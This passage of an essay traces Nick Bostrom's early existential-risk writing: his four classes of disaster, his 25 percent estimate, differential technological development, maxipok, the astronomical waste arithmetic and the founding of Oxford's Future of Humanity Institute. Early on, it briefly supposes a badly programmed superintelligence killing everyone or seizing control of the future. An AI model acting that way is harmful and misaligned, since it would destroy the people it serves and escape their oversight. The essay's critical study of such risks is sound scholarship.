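A bang is a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, that drives intelligent life extinct. For example, a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem might turn all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. Bostrom listed the bangs in a rough order of probability, which he offered as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, and engineered germs fifth. He had a recent example of how easily work on germs could go wrong. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice had accidentally created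 a form of mousepox that killed half of even the vaccinated animals, and they had published the work openly. Asteroids and runaway global warming were at the bottom of the list.

In a crunch, human life continues but people permanently lose the chance to become posthuman. For instance, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement might take over the world and use advanced surveillance or mind control to make rebellion impossible. It could then permanently halt technological progress. Bostrom's literary model was *Brave New World*, by Julian Huxley's brother Aldous.

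In a shriek, somebody becomes posthuman, but the result is only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first person to upload their mind might use the extra speed and memory to make themselves smarter, with each improved version better at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, the upload could become far more capable than everybody else and prevent them from following. The posthuman world would then reflect one selfish person's preferences.

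In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but then gradually and irreversibly loses the things we value. Bostrom worried most about evolution, which would speed up enormously once minds could copy themselves almost instantly. Some of these minds would use all their resources for growth. Others, whom he called "hobbyists", would use some of theirs for activities we value that bring no economic return. If both groups start with equal resources, and the first doubles its resources every year while the hobbyists devote a tenth of theirs to play and so grow only 1.9-fold, the first group will have about 170 times as much after a century. With perfectly secure property rights, the hobbyists would merely become insignificant. Without such rights, they might die out, leaving a universe full of busy minds that perhaps weren't even conscious.

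Bostrom thought the only remedy might be a "singleton", a single agency at the highest level that could tax the fast growers to protect everybody else. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. The proposal is a little awkward because such a powerful institution could also close off the future it was meant to protect, and Bostrom's leading example of a crunch was a world government that nobody can overthrow.

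Only the bang makes sense without transhumanism. A crunch is a failure to become posthuman, while shrieks and whimpers are ways for a posthuman future to turn out badly. In one of the crunches, "technological arrest", becoming posthuman turns out to be too difficult, without anyone deliberately preventing it. Even if people then lived in peace and comfort for Sagan's ten million years and nobody died early, Bostrom would still call it an existential disaster.

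Bostrom concluded from this that we shouldn't blame technology for existential risks, because without it our chances of avoiding an existential disaster would be nil. He acknowledged that this follows from how he had defined his terms. It wouldn't persuade people who think a permanently human world could be good, since they would not call that outcome a disaster. The conclusion bears directly on his argument with Joy, but Joy's proposal was narrower than a permanent halt, since he wanted to give up only certain technologies. To show that giving up those technologies would be a crunch, Bostrom would have to show that nobody could become posthuman without them.

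Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends less on transhumanism than his classification does. Someone who thinks that humanity's potential lies in justice, or in knowing God, could accept the definition and list different disasters. The classification is transhumanist because it reflects Bostrom's own view of what our potential is. It also warned transhumanists, since two of its four classes of disaster begin after somebody has become posthuman, whereas Yudkowsky's early plans had treated the arrival of superhuman intelligence as the end goal.

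Beard and Torres point out that Bostrom's four classes sort disasters by how they end, whereas most researchers, including Bostrom, went on studying them by cause. The same cause can belong to more than one class. Bostrom listed a badly programmed superintelligence as a bang, because it could kill everyone, and also as a shriek, because it could take over and create a stunted posthuman world.

### "Lower than 25% would be misguided"

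Bostrom wrote that in his "subjective opinion" it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 percent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no time limit, so the figure can't be compared with estimates for the next century. It also covers all four classes of existential risk, not only extinction. A reader who doesn't consider staying human a disaster would exclude crunches, but this wouldn't lower Bostrom's figure much, because he thought crunches far less likely than bangs.

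The direct way to get such a number is to estimate the probability of each disaster and add them up. That requires guesses about technologies that don't exist yet. For example, one has to guess how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against nanobots than to build a destructive nanobot. Bostrom therefore also looked for indirect evidence, which depends less on such details.

Bostrom began with Hanson's Great Filter, which may still lie ahead of us. Several steps in our past, including the first self-replicating molecules and the first complex cells, could have been improbable enough to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations, so he concluded that we couldn't infer very much from the filter. Finding life that arose independently on another planet would change that, and he thought many-celled organisms would be especially depressing to find.

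His next argument concerned observation selection, the way our evidence depends on our being here to collect it. The best-known example is Leslie's doomsday argument. Bostrom thought it was a mistake to apply it to our actual situation, and Hanson also rejected it in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*. Even so, observation selection makes our long survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose humans have been around for 2,000 centuries. If natural disasters had a 1 percent chance of wiping us out in each century, our chance of getting this far would be about one in 500 million, so the true danger seems to be much lower. But with enough planets, somebody will get this far even if the danger is high, and only survivors can do this calculation. Bostrom admitted that nobody yet knew how to correct for this properly.

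Bostrom devised the simulation argument himself. A posthuman civilisation might have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people inside them. If there were a thousand simulated histories for every real one, almost everybody with experiences like ours would be simulated, and we should suspect that we are too. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to believe either that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, or that hardly any posthumans run such simulations. Bostrom considered this pessimistic, because either belief rules out many of the futures that people hope for. But it doesn't follow that we are likely to die out, since posthumans might have no interest in simulating their ancestors, or think it wrong.

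None of these arguments establishes a probability of 25 percent, or any other number. One is inconclusive by Bostrom's own account, another mostly removes a source of comfort, and the last divides our uncertainty among three strange possibilities. Most of the support for his estimate comes from the simpler observation that the gravest dangers on his list are man-made and recent, so our long survival is no evidence about them. That is a good reason for concern, but it is compatible with a probability of 5 percent or 60 percent. Bostrom seems to have known how uncertain his estimate was, since he added that even a probability of about 1 percent would deserve very serious attention.

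He also suspected that films and novels distort our sense of what is plausible. Human heroes who defeat an army of robots make a better story than a species that suddenly goes extinct, so sudden extinction seems far-fetched even if it is much more likely. He called this "good-story bias". He was careful not to rely on it, because psychologists' findings on how well people judge risks were mixed.

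### Slowing some technologies and hurrying others

Bostrom first recommended more research. He complained that scholars had written more about the habits of the dung fly than about existential risks, and he thought a million dollars would make a vast difference to the subject but very little to world peace. His more ordinary proposals included more money for tracking asteroids, better monitoring of epidemics, and a public watchdog to review conceivably dangerous physics experiments.

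Bostrom's most influential proposal starts, as Drexler's had, from the weakness of bans. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a few violations do little harm, but not for self-replicating nanobots. Bostrom argued that people can instead affect how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He called for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

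Drexler had wanted much the same for nanotechnology in 1986. Bostrom made it a general principle, which he called differential technological development. This gave people an alternative to both More's and Joy's positions, but it requires them to know in advance which technologies will be protective. That can be hard to predict, as when the mousepox researchers created a deadlier virus while working on pest control.

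Bostrom's application of the principle to AI shows how hard this can be. He put superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" and wanted it early. He reasoned that we would have to face its dangers sooner or later anyway, and that a superintelligence could help with other threats, for example by designing defences against nanobots much faster than people could. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it helped people upload human minds first.

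To illustrate the argument with made-up numbers, suppose that superintelligence and nanotechnology each carry a 20 percent risk of disaster, and that a superintelligence that turned out well would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2 percent. If nanotechnology comes first, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent. If superintelligence comes first, it is 0.8 × 0.98, or about 78 percent. This assumes that superintelligence is equally risky whenever it arrives. If hurrying leaves less time to learn how to build it safely, its risk rises, and above about 35 percent the advantage disappears. The case also weakens if nanotechnology is a long way off, because there is then less danger for superintelligence to prevent.

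Yudkowsky had defended his race to superintelligence on similar grounds in 1999, but he had not counted AI among the likely causes of extinction. Bostrom ranked AI near the top of his list, but he still wanted it developed soon.

### Force as a last resort

Differential development fails if one country refuses to take part. Bostrom asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, that destructive nanobots are much easier to design than defences against them, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. Eventually some terrorist or lone psychopath would destroy the biosphere. He thought responsible countries should agree to restrict and monitor the use of assemblers until defences were ready, and should pressure any country that refused to join. They should threaten force if persuasion failed, and use it if necessary.

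He argued that in this extreme case, the need to save humanity overrides the usual rule against attacking a sovereign country. He considered developing such a technology without adequate regulation to be an act of aggression itself, more dangerous to the rest of the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The attackers should still do no more than necessary, he added, and perhaps compensate the population afterwards. He wanted the public to accept the principle in advance because democracies find it hard to act before they have seen what is at stake, and the first demonstration might itself be an existential catastrophe.

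The conclusion is hard to resist if one grants everything in the example, but real governments will not know that much. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and a doctrine that treats research as aggression would make such errors easier. Drexler had also raised the practical objection that some of the countries that refuse may have nuclear weapons, and Bostrom did not answer it. Bostrom said he would prefer an international security system capable of preventing arms races, but he left open how to build one.

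### Maxipok

Bostrom summed up his ethical advice in a rule of thumb he called "maxipok": "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome". An okay outcome is any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He meant the rule for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and he acknowledged there are other moral aims.

Bostrom distinguished maxipok from "maximin", the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction will always remain, since a bubble of altered physics from a distant galaxy could in principle destroy us at any moment. Every policy therefore has the same worst case, and under maximin we should enjoy ourselves while we can. Bostrom called that option "indisputably attractive" but rejected it because humanity might survive.

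Maxipok also differs from maximising expected value. Suppose one policy has a 90 percent chance of an okay future worth 100 units, another has an 89 percent chance of an okay future worth 150, and disaster is worth nothing. The first policy is better under maxipok, although its expected value is 90 units, against about 134 for the second. The two rules tend to agree when all okay futures are roughly equally good, or when people can't tell in advance which policies lead to the better ones. Later critics of maxipok would emphasise its difference from maximising expected value.

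The goal of maxipok is an okay future, not necessarily the best possible one. But a peaceful, prosperous world in which nobody can ever become posthuman is not okay, because it is a crunch, one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. Under his classification, maxipok therefore means maximising the chance of a reasonably good *posthuman* future. Someone who isn't a transhumanist can adopt the rule, but will have to redefine "okay".

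### Whether delay is a disaster

Bostrom regretted that work on existential risks offers so little emotional reward because these risks don't currently cause suffering to any living creature. In a footnote, he allowed that on one view of what makes a posthuman future desirable, the roughly 150,000 deaths that occur every day are part of an existential disaster that is already happening.

Bostrom explained this view in his discussion of shrieks. Many people now alive want very much not to die, and would like the chance to become posthuman themselves. Perhaps much of the value of a posthuman world depends on as many of them as possible being in it. If so, a future that arrives after nearly all of them are dead has lost most of its value, however well it goes for those who come later. Even a smooth transition eighty years away would then be "a major existential risk", unless doctors found a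 way to extend life in the meantime or most people had themselves frozen. Bostrom said that this premise raised a profound problem about value, which he would not try to resolve.

The definition of an okay future can change which route maxipok favours. Suppose a fast route gives humanity a 70 percent chance of a good posthuman future in 30 years, while a careful route gives it a 90 percent chance in 100 years. Maxipok normally favours the careful route. But if an okay future has to include most of the people alive today, the careful route has almost no chance of producing one, so maxipok favours the fast route. The person-affecting view of value also favours the fast route, because on that view we have no reason to wait for the sake of people who will exist only if humanity survives.

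Bostrom's companion essay, *Transhumanist Values* (2003), which he had already drafted when he wrote the paper, called global security the "most fundamental and nonnegotiable requirement" of the transhumanist project, since extinct people cannot become posthuman. He also wanted everyone to have the opportunity to become posthuman, including people alive now. To show that existing people matter in their own right, he imagined painlessly killing all six billion of them and replacing them with six billion very similar new people. This would obviously be wrong, and he thought it would be wrong for a similar reason to let the present population die out and give the benefits only to its successors. Because 150,000 people died each day, he concluded that we should move as quickly as possible, "other things being equal".

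That qualification gives safety priority whenever the two conflict. The essay doesn't really explain why someone who will die during the delay should agree. Extinction would prevent anyone from becoming posthuman, but a long enough delay would also rule it out for everyone now living, and Bostrom had just argued that people are not replaceable.

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026) worked out what follows if only existing people count. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If launching the superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years, which is greater than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97 percent.

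The calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. If safety improves over time, Bostrom finds that waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years unless the initial risk is very high and progress on safety is slow. He deliberately left the interests of possible future generations for another paper. A total utilitarian does count those interests, and would consider it a catastrophic mistake to accept anything like a 97 percent chance of extinction to give the present population longer lives.

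## 2003: the astronomical waste argument, step by step

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom asked what humanity loses, on a total utilitarian view, by settling space late. The paper is seven pages long and appeared in *Utilitas*, a journal for scholars of utilitarianism. In 2002 Bostrom had asked how humanity might fail to become posthuman, but the words "transhumanist" and "posthuman" do not appear in the 2003 paper.

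Stars are shining on empty space. Their energy could support people living good lives, and nobody can recover it once it is gone. Bostrom concluded that for every year before humanity settles space, a certain number of people who would have lived on that year's energy will never exist. He called this loss astronomical waste. Many later writers use the phrase for the far larger loss if humanity never settles space. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, a reference entry on a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), suggests "astronomical stakes" for that second meaning. Bostrom's argument depends on comparing the two losses.

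### How many lives a second

Bostrom limited himself to the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, and took it to contain about 10¹³ stars. He supposed that a civilisation with advanced nanotechnology could use each star to power 10⁴² computing operations a second, and that running a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The number of minds that could run at the same time is then

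10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

If each of them lives for a century, a century's delay means the loss of 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3.2 billion seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, a figure Bostrom rounded up to 10²⁹.

The speed of the minds makes no difference. A mind running a thousand times faster than a brain would get through a century of experience in about five weeks, but it would use a thousand times as much computing power during that time. The many millions of years that ships would need to reach the farthest stars don't matter either. If humanity sets out a century late and otherwise follows the same course, it reaches every star a century late.

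Bostrom also made an estimate without digital minds. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay would then mean about 3 × 10¹³ fewer lives. This is a million billion times smaller than the other estimate, but still some 5,000 times the number of people on earth in 2003.

### Where the numbers came from

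Bostrom's paper opens with an earlier estimate by Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, published in the transhumanists' journal. *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (Ćirković, 2002) treated the supercluster's starlight as wasted computing. Ćirković took the supercluster to be 10¹² times as bright as the Sun, and assumed that a civilisation could use a tenth of the energy to run computers kept as cold as deep space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. Physics sets a minimum energy for processing one bit of information at a given temperature. At that minimum, the usable energy from a century of starlight could process about 5 × 10⁶⁹ bits. Ćirković divided this by 10²³ bits per person, a measure of human complexity that he took from the physicist Freeman Dyson, to get 5 × 10⁴⁶ lives lost per century.

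Bostrom thought this was too generous for a lower bound, since no known technology could come close to using so much of the energy. The last step also looks wrong, because Dyson's 10²³ bits is roughly the entropy a human body produces in one second, not in a lifetime. If a life needs that many bits every second for a century, Ćirković's total drops to about 2 × 10³⁷, close to what Bostrom found by a different method.

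Bostrom's figure of 10⁴² operations per star came from Robert Bradbury, who discussed his ideas at length on the Extropian list. Bradbury had imagined a "Matrioshka brain", a computer built as a set of shells around a star, nested like Russian dolls. Each shell would use the waste heat of the one inside it, so the inner shells would run very hot and the outer ones very cold. In December 1999 Bradbury told the list that his paper was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation, and Bostrom still cited it as an unpublished manuscript in 2003.

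The figure is based on a mechanical computer that Drexler designed in *Nanosystems* (1992), in which tiny sliding rods do the job of transistors. Bostrom (2001) wrote in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that one the size of a sugar cube would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. Bradbury put the cube's power consumption at 100,000 watts, which gives 10¹⁶ instructions per joule. Freitas gave the same efficiency in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999). The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ joules a second, and multiplying that by the efficiency gives 4 × 10⁴² instructions a second.

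Nobody had built a rod computer, so the "strong case" Bostrom saw for its feasibility was theoretical. Bradbury considered himself cautious, and wrote in another message to the list, *M-Brain memories*, that he had tried to depend only on technologies "that we have or will soon have". In *Matrioshka Brain*, Eddison, Marsden and colleagues (2017) calculated that the structure would be 9 × 10¹⁸ times as powerful as the best supercomputer of the time, or about 10³⁶ operations a second. That is a million times less than Bradbury's figure. With this lower estimate, Bostrom's calculation gives 10³² lives a century, or about 3 × 10²² a second.

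In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom had made his own estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he treated as on the order of 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to duplicate much of its work. He also cited Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* for the higher range.

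The roboticist Hans Moravec had used a different method, starting with the retina because computers could already do its job of detecting edges and movement. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is 100,000 times larger, so matching it should take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second. If he was right, the supercluster could hold a thousand times as many minds as Bostrom said.

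Nearly all the inputs to the digital estimate came from transhumanist circles. Bradbury was an active member of the Extropian list, and Drexler and Kurzweil were two of the authors its members read most. Moravec published his method in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), in the first volume of the transhumanists' journal. Ćirković wrote that cosmology is interesting "from a transhumanist perspective" because an evolving universe limits how fully civilisations can achieve their goals. Only the count of stars belongs to ordinary astronomy, and Bostrom gave no source for it.

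The argument's moral premises came from outside transhumanism. Bostrom cited the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt for the view that utilitarians shouldn't discount the future. The British Academy paid Bostrom's salary, and he thanked Ćirković and Hanson for their comments, as well as John Broome, Roger Crisp and James Lenman, academic philosophers who had no part in the movement.

Bostrom had used the same computing figures in his simulation argument, and the two arguments are in some tension. If civilisations can run so many minds, we may be living in a simulation ourselves, and the stars we hope to settle may not exist. In the 2001 draft, Bostrom considered that whoever runs our simulation might switch it off when we were about to become posthuman, because simulating a posthuman civilisation would take too much computing power. He suggested dividing our belief about evenly among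 three possibilities. One is that we are living in a simulation, and another is that we are almost certain never to become posthuman, so this would cut the expected number of future digital lives by about two-thirds, a small correction when 10³⁸ lives are at stake in every century.

### The case for hurrying

On these figures, settling space one second sooner would create about 10²⁹ lives, or 10¹³ by the biological estimate. Bostrom pointed out that few other good causes could compete with that. A utilitarian would apparently do best to put all available money into speeding up technology, or simply into economic growth.

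Ćirković had come to much the same conclusion. He measured a civilisation's success by its total number of "observer-moments", the short stretches of experience of everyone who ever lives in it. In some models of the universe, this total has no limit. A civilisation could keep collecting energy from an ever larger region and, as Dyson had proposed, make it last forever by living more and more slowly at lower and lower temperatures. Even if it started a century late, it would still have an infinite future.

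In the late 1990s, however, astronomers studying distant supernovae found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. This means that signals from beyond a certain distance can never reach us, and that nothing will cool by itself below a certain temperature. Dyson's method eventually stops working, and the total number of observer-moments is finite. Ćirković compared this to a civilisation that has been planning at leisure and suddenly learns that its resources are running out. He thought such a civilisation should start settling other stars early.

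He did mention existential risks, citing a draft of Bostrom's paper, but he treated them as another reason to hurry. A civilisation that hasn't yet spread out is easier to destroy, so he thought that waiting would lose even more than his estimate showed. He also warned that too much caution about space could lose a "substantial fraction" of all the experiences humanity might have. His numbers do not support that claim. Stars will shine for many billions of years, and if the future lasts ten billion, a century's delay loses only one part in a hundred million of it. That is still a huge number of lives because the total is so large.

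The EA Forum entry puts numbers on this comparison, following the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The universe is more than ten billion years old, so we shouldn't expect its usable resources to shrink by much more than one part in ten billion each year. A decade's delay would therefore lose about a billionth of everything humanity could achieve. A 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade means an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

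### From speed to safety

Bostrom made the same turn in a few sentences, without writing out the mathematics. Suppose that a settled supercluster would last for *T* years and produce the same value, *v*, in each of them, and that humanity has a probability *p* of getting that far. The expected value of the future is *p* × *v* × *T*. A precaution would raise the probability by Δ*p* but would delay everything by *d* years, which makes the expected value (*p* + Δ*p*) × *v* × (*T* − *d*). If we set the two equal and solve for *d*, we get the longest delay worth accepting. When Δ*p* is small, it is approximately

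*d* = (Δ*p* ÷ *p*) × *T*.

In the exact answer, the divisor is *p* + Δ*p* instead of *p*. This divisor is a probability, so it cannot be greater than 1, and the acceptable delay must be at least Δ*p* × *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years. If *T* is one billion years, a precaution that raises the chance of success by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least 10 million years, which explains Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years." If the chance of success starts at 50 percent and the future lasts ten billion years, the acceptable delay for the same one-point increase is about 200 million years.

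The value *v* and the number of people both cancel out. Ćirković's 10⁴⁶, Bostrom's 10³⁸ and the biological 10²³ all lead to the same conclusion, because a larger population increases the loss from delay and the loss from failure in the same proportion. The conclusion requires only that the future could be very long compared with any delay we are likely to cause, so the calculations about rods, retinas and shells around stars don't affect whether safety or speed should come first.

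The size of the future population does matter when we compare safety with other good causes. Consider a one-in-a-trillion reduction in the risk of extinction. If humanity would otherwise stay on earth for ten million years, the assumption behind Sagan's estimate of 500 trillion future people, the reduction saves 500 lives in expectation. If humanity would otherwise fill the supercluster with biological humans for a billion years, there would be about 10³⁰ people, and the same reduction saves 10¹⁸ lives in expectation. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk should be priority number one, two, three and four for a standard utilitarian. That conclusion depends on multiplying huge populations by tiny probabilities, which several later philosophers have refused to do.

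Bostrom also wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the probability of eventual colonisation would outweigh any effect on its timing. This isn't quite true, because if the future lasts a billion years, arriving a year sooner is worth a billionth of the future's value, and a smaller change in probability would not outweigh that. But most existential risk comes from new technologies, according to the EA Forum entry, and it is hard to see how anyone could bring a powerful technology forward by a year without changing the risk by more than one in a billion.

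Bostrom simplified the utilitarian aim of maximising expected welfare to "Minimize existential risk!" Like maxipok, this rule gives no guidance to someone who could make a safe future better.

### When waiting is dangerous

The formula justifies a long delay only if the delay makes success more likely. Waiting can also make success less likely, because a nuclear war or pandemic may happen in the meantime, and some dangers may persist until humanity has the technology it is postponing.

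Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful new technology would make humanity permanently safe if it went well, but using it today would have a 20 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Each year of research reduces that risk by a twentieth of its current level. But in each year of waiting, there is a 0.2 percent chance that other dangers destroy humanity.

| Years of waiting | Chance of surviving the wait | Chance that the technology then goes well | Overall chance of success |
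|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 98.0% | 88.0% | 86.3% |
| 33 | 93.6% | 96.3% | 90.2% |
| 100 | 81.9% | 99.9% | 81.8% |
| 200 | 67.0% | almost 100% | 67.0% |

The best choice is to wait 33 years. After that, another year of waiting adds more risk than another year of research removes from the technology. Waiting a century is hardly better than not waiting at all, and waiting two centuries is much worse, even though the technology is almost perfectly safe by then. The starlight wasted during the wait doesn't affect this result, because it amounts to at most 200 years' worth out of a billion.

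If the other dangers were worse, the best wait would be shorter. At 2 percent a year, it would be better not to wait at all, because the first year of research raises the chance of success only from 80 to 81 percent, and the danger of that year more than cancels the gain. A total utilitarian could therefore be in a great hurry for the sake of safety. Bostrom had already argued this way in 2002, when he wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. Ćirković's point about vulnerable civilisations is also good, but it concerns *p*. If colonies in space would protect humanity, we should build them soon for that reason, and the lives lost to delay add almost nothing to the case.

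Two people can accept every step of the argument and still disagree about whether to slow a technology down, because they disagree about how fast research reduces the technology's risk and how dangerous the world would be without it.

### If only existing people count

Bostrom then considered what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. On the version he discussed, our obligations are mainly to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. He explained in a note why, in practice, these obligations are almost entirely to people alive today. Almost anything that significantly affects the future also changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so different sperm fertilise different eggs, and two policies lead to two different sets of future people. Almost nobody in the far future would exist under both policies, so choosing one over the other makes almost nobody there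 better or worse off.

Suppose first that nobody alive in 2003 will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space. In an extinction, about six billion people would each lose 40 more years of life on average, or 240 billion years in total. Reducing the probability of extinction by one in a million would therefore be worth 240,000 years of life, as much as saving 6,000 people of average age. This is a great deal of good, but a big vaccination programme might do as much. Bostrom concluded that a person-affecting utilitarian should consider extinction a very important problem, but not one that dominates everything else. Which problem they should work on would depend on where they could help most.

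This changes if some people now alive might become posthuman. Bostrom wrote that this could happen through a technological singularity within their lifetimes, or through medical nanotechnology that stopped and reversed ageing. He cited Vinge, Freitas, Moravec, Kurzweil and Drexler, several of whom expected such developments within decades. He argued that because technological forecasting is so unreliable, even readers who distrusted these forecasts shouldn't put the chance of people now alive becoming posthuman below about 1 percent.

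The argument for 1 percent is weak. Forecasters' poor record is a good reason not to be certain, but we can't derive a probability from it. The same argument would apply to other promises of an enormously long life, including religious ones, and most people would not accept a minimum of 1 percent for each.

Still, if we grant the 1 percent, the benefits could be immense. Bostrom acknowledged that extra wealth does little for people who already have enough, and that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. But posthumans might have better ways to turn resources into well-being, such as expanding their minds or living longer. If each extra year is worth about as much as the last, a 1 percent chance of a billion years of life is worth 10 million years, compared with the 40 someone could otherwise expect. Extinction would take this chance away as well, which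 gives the person-affecting utilitarian a much stronger reason to prevent it.

The person-affecting utilitarian also has a strong reason to hurry, because people alive today benefit only if humanity survives and they themselves live until the technology arrives. The 150,000 deaths a day came to 55 million a year, or 0.9 percent of the six billion people then alive. On this view, a year's delay loses nearly 1 percent of the value at stake, about nine million times the share lost on the total utilitarian view, which is perhaps a billionth.

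In the example above, suppose that 0.9 percent of the people now alive die in each year of waiting and so miss the benefits. The best wait falls from 33 years to about two. If society nevertheless waited the full 33 years, the average person's chance of living to enjoy a good outcome would fall from 80 percent to 67 percent, even though humanity's own chance would have risen to 90. Neither the technology nor the risks have changed. The only difference is whose lives count. (Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence works out such trade-offs in far more detail.)

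Bostrom played this down in his summary of the paper, where he wrote that person-affecting utilitarians should accept "a modified version" of the conclusion about safety. In the paper itself, he wrote that their view should lead them to emphasise the speed of technological development, and to balance the risk of people dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everybody. He had left this problem unresolved in 2002, when he wondered whether a posthuman future would lose most of its value if nearly everyone now living had missed it. He now had an answer for each moral theory, but he didn't say which theory was right.

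### What the argument takes for granted

The first assumption is that the value of lives adds up, so one person's happiness counts just as much however many other people are happy. Bostrom wrote that the argument works equally well for someone who instead values friendship, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, as long as more of it is better. He thought only a significant part of what matters had to add up this way. If half of a civilisation's value lay in its diversity, which might hardly increase beyond a certain population, the other half could still be astronomical.

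Someone might go further and hold that *all* value levels off, so that a supercluster full of people is only twice as good as one thriving planet. Safety would still come before speed, because a short delay would lose almost no value. But the loss from extinction would no longer be so large that it outweighed every other cause.

Discounting is a more serious difficulty. Bostrom said that the conclusion could tolerate some discounting of future goods, but he didn't say how much. At a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year, the entire future counts for roughly as much as 1,000 years would without discounting. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten or twenty years, instead of the ten million it is worth without discounting. That is still a good reason to put safety before speed in most practical decisions. At 5 percent a year, the same reduction in risk is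 worth a delay of only a few months.

Discounting reduces the astronomical numbers much more. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross our galaxy. Over that time, even 0.1 percent a year reduces the value of a life by a factor of more than 10⁴³. A century's 10³⁸ lives would then count for less than one life today, and the rest of the supercluster is much farther away. So the big numbers require either no discounting of well-being or a rate that falls almost to zero. Bostrom had a different reservation, that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if our actions could affect infinitely many people, but he set that possibility aside.

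The argument also assumes that the future lives would be worth living. Bostrom called this a weak assumption, because most people think lives are typically worthwhile now, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could surely provide minimally good conditions. But such a civilisation might not provide them. The "whimper" he had feared most in 2002, a universe of busy and perhaps unconscious minds, is one example. If the future lives contained more suffering than happiness, the calculation would reverse, and a delay would be a benefit.

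Finally, humanity's delay wastes the stars only if no other civilisation would use them. Ćirković assumed that we are the first technological civilisation in the supercluster. Bostrom chose the supercluster rather than a larger region partly because the larger the region, the more likely it is that another civilisation will reach part of it before we do.

### Which steps need posthumans

The estimate of 10²⁹ lives a second requires conscious minds that run on computers, a possibility that Bostrom conceded in the 2001 draft was "not entirely uncontroversial". The 10²³ people in the biological estimate could be ordinary humans who age and die at around 100. But the nearest large galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, and even if their ship travelled at almost the speed of light, some 100,000 generations would pass on Earth before it arrived. Spreading ordinary humans across the supercluster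 may therefore take something like posthuman technology.

Someone who finds transhumanism absurd can still accept all of the reasoning for putting safety before speed, because it does not depend on posthumans or space travel. Parfit thought the earth might remain habitable for another billion years. With that figure in the formula, one percentage point of extra safety is again worth at least 10 million years of delay in reaching any better state of the world, even just a peaceful planet without poverty.

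Bostrom's larger conclusion, that a utilitarian should work to minimise existential risk, depends on what counts as an existential disaster. He repeated his 2002 definition, which includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, and treated failing to colonise space as the loss to avoid. By the biological estimate, a humanity that stayed on earth with 10 billion people would reach only one ten-trillionth of its possible population. A total utilitarian has to consider this a disaster, even if everyone is content. In 2002, Bostrom had called a permanently human world a disaster because nobody in it could become posthuman. The 2003 paper replaces this transhumanist reason for condemning much the same world with a total utilitarian one, that it would contain too few people.

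Only the person-affecting branch of the argument depends on transhumanist hopes. On that branch, preventing extinction has no special priority and faster technological progress has no astronomical benefit unless people alive today have some chance of living long enough to enjoy a posthuman future. If they do, every year of delay deprives millions of them of that chance.

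## 2005–2024: the Future of Humanity Institute makes it an academic field

When "Astronomical Waste" came out, Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Two years later he was running his own institute there, thanks to James Martin, an author who had made his money in information technology and believed that the twenty-first century would make or break humanity.

Julian Savulescu, an Oxford philosopher who worked on human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research on the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's fundraisers. According to a story staff later told Ough, Martin sat next to Bostrom at a dinner and was "blown away" by his talk of existential risk and transhumanism, but Bostrom remembers no single turning point. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, its largest gift until then, and a small part of it paid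 for the Future of Humanity Institute.

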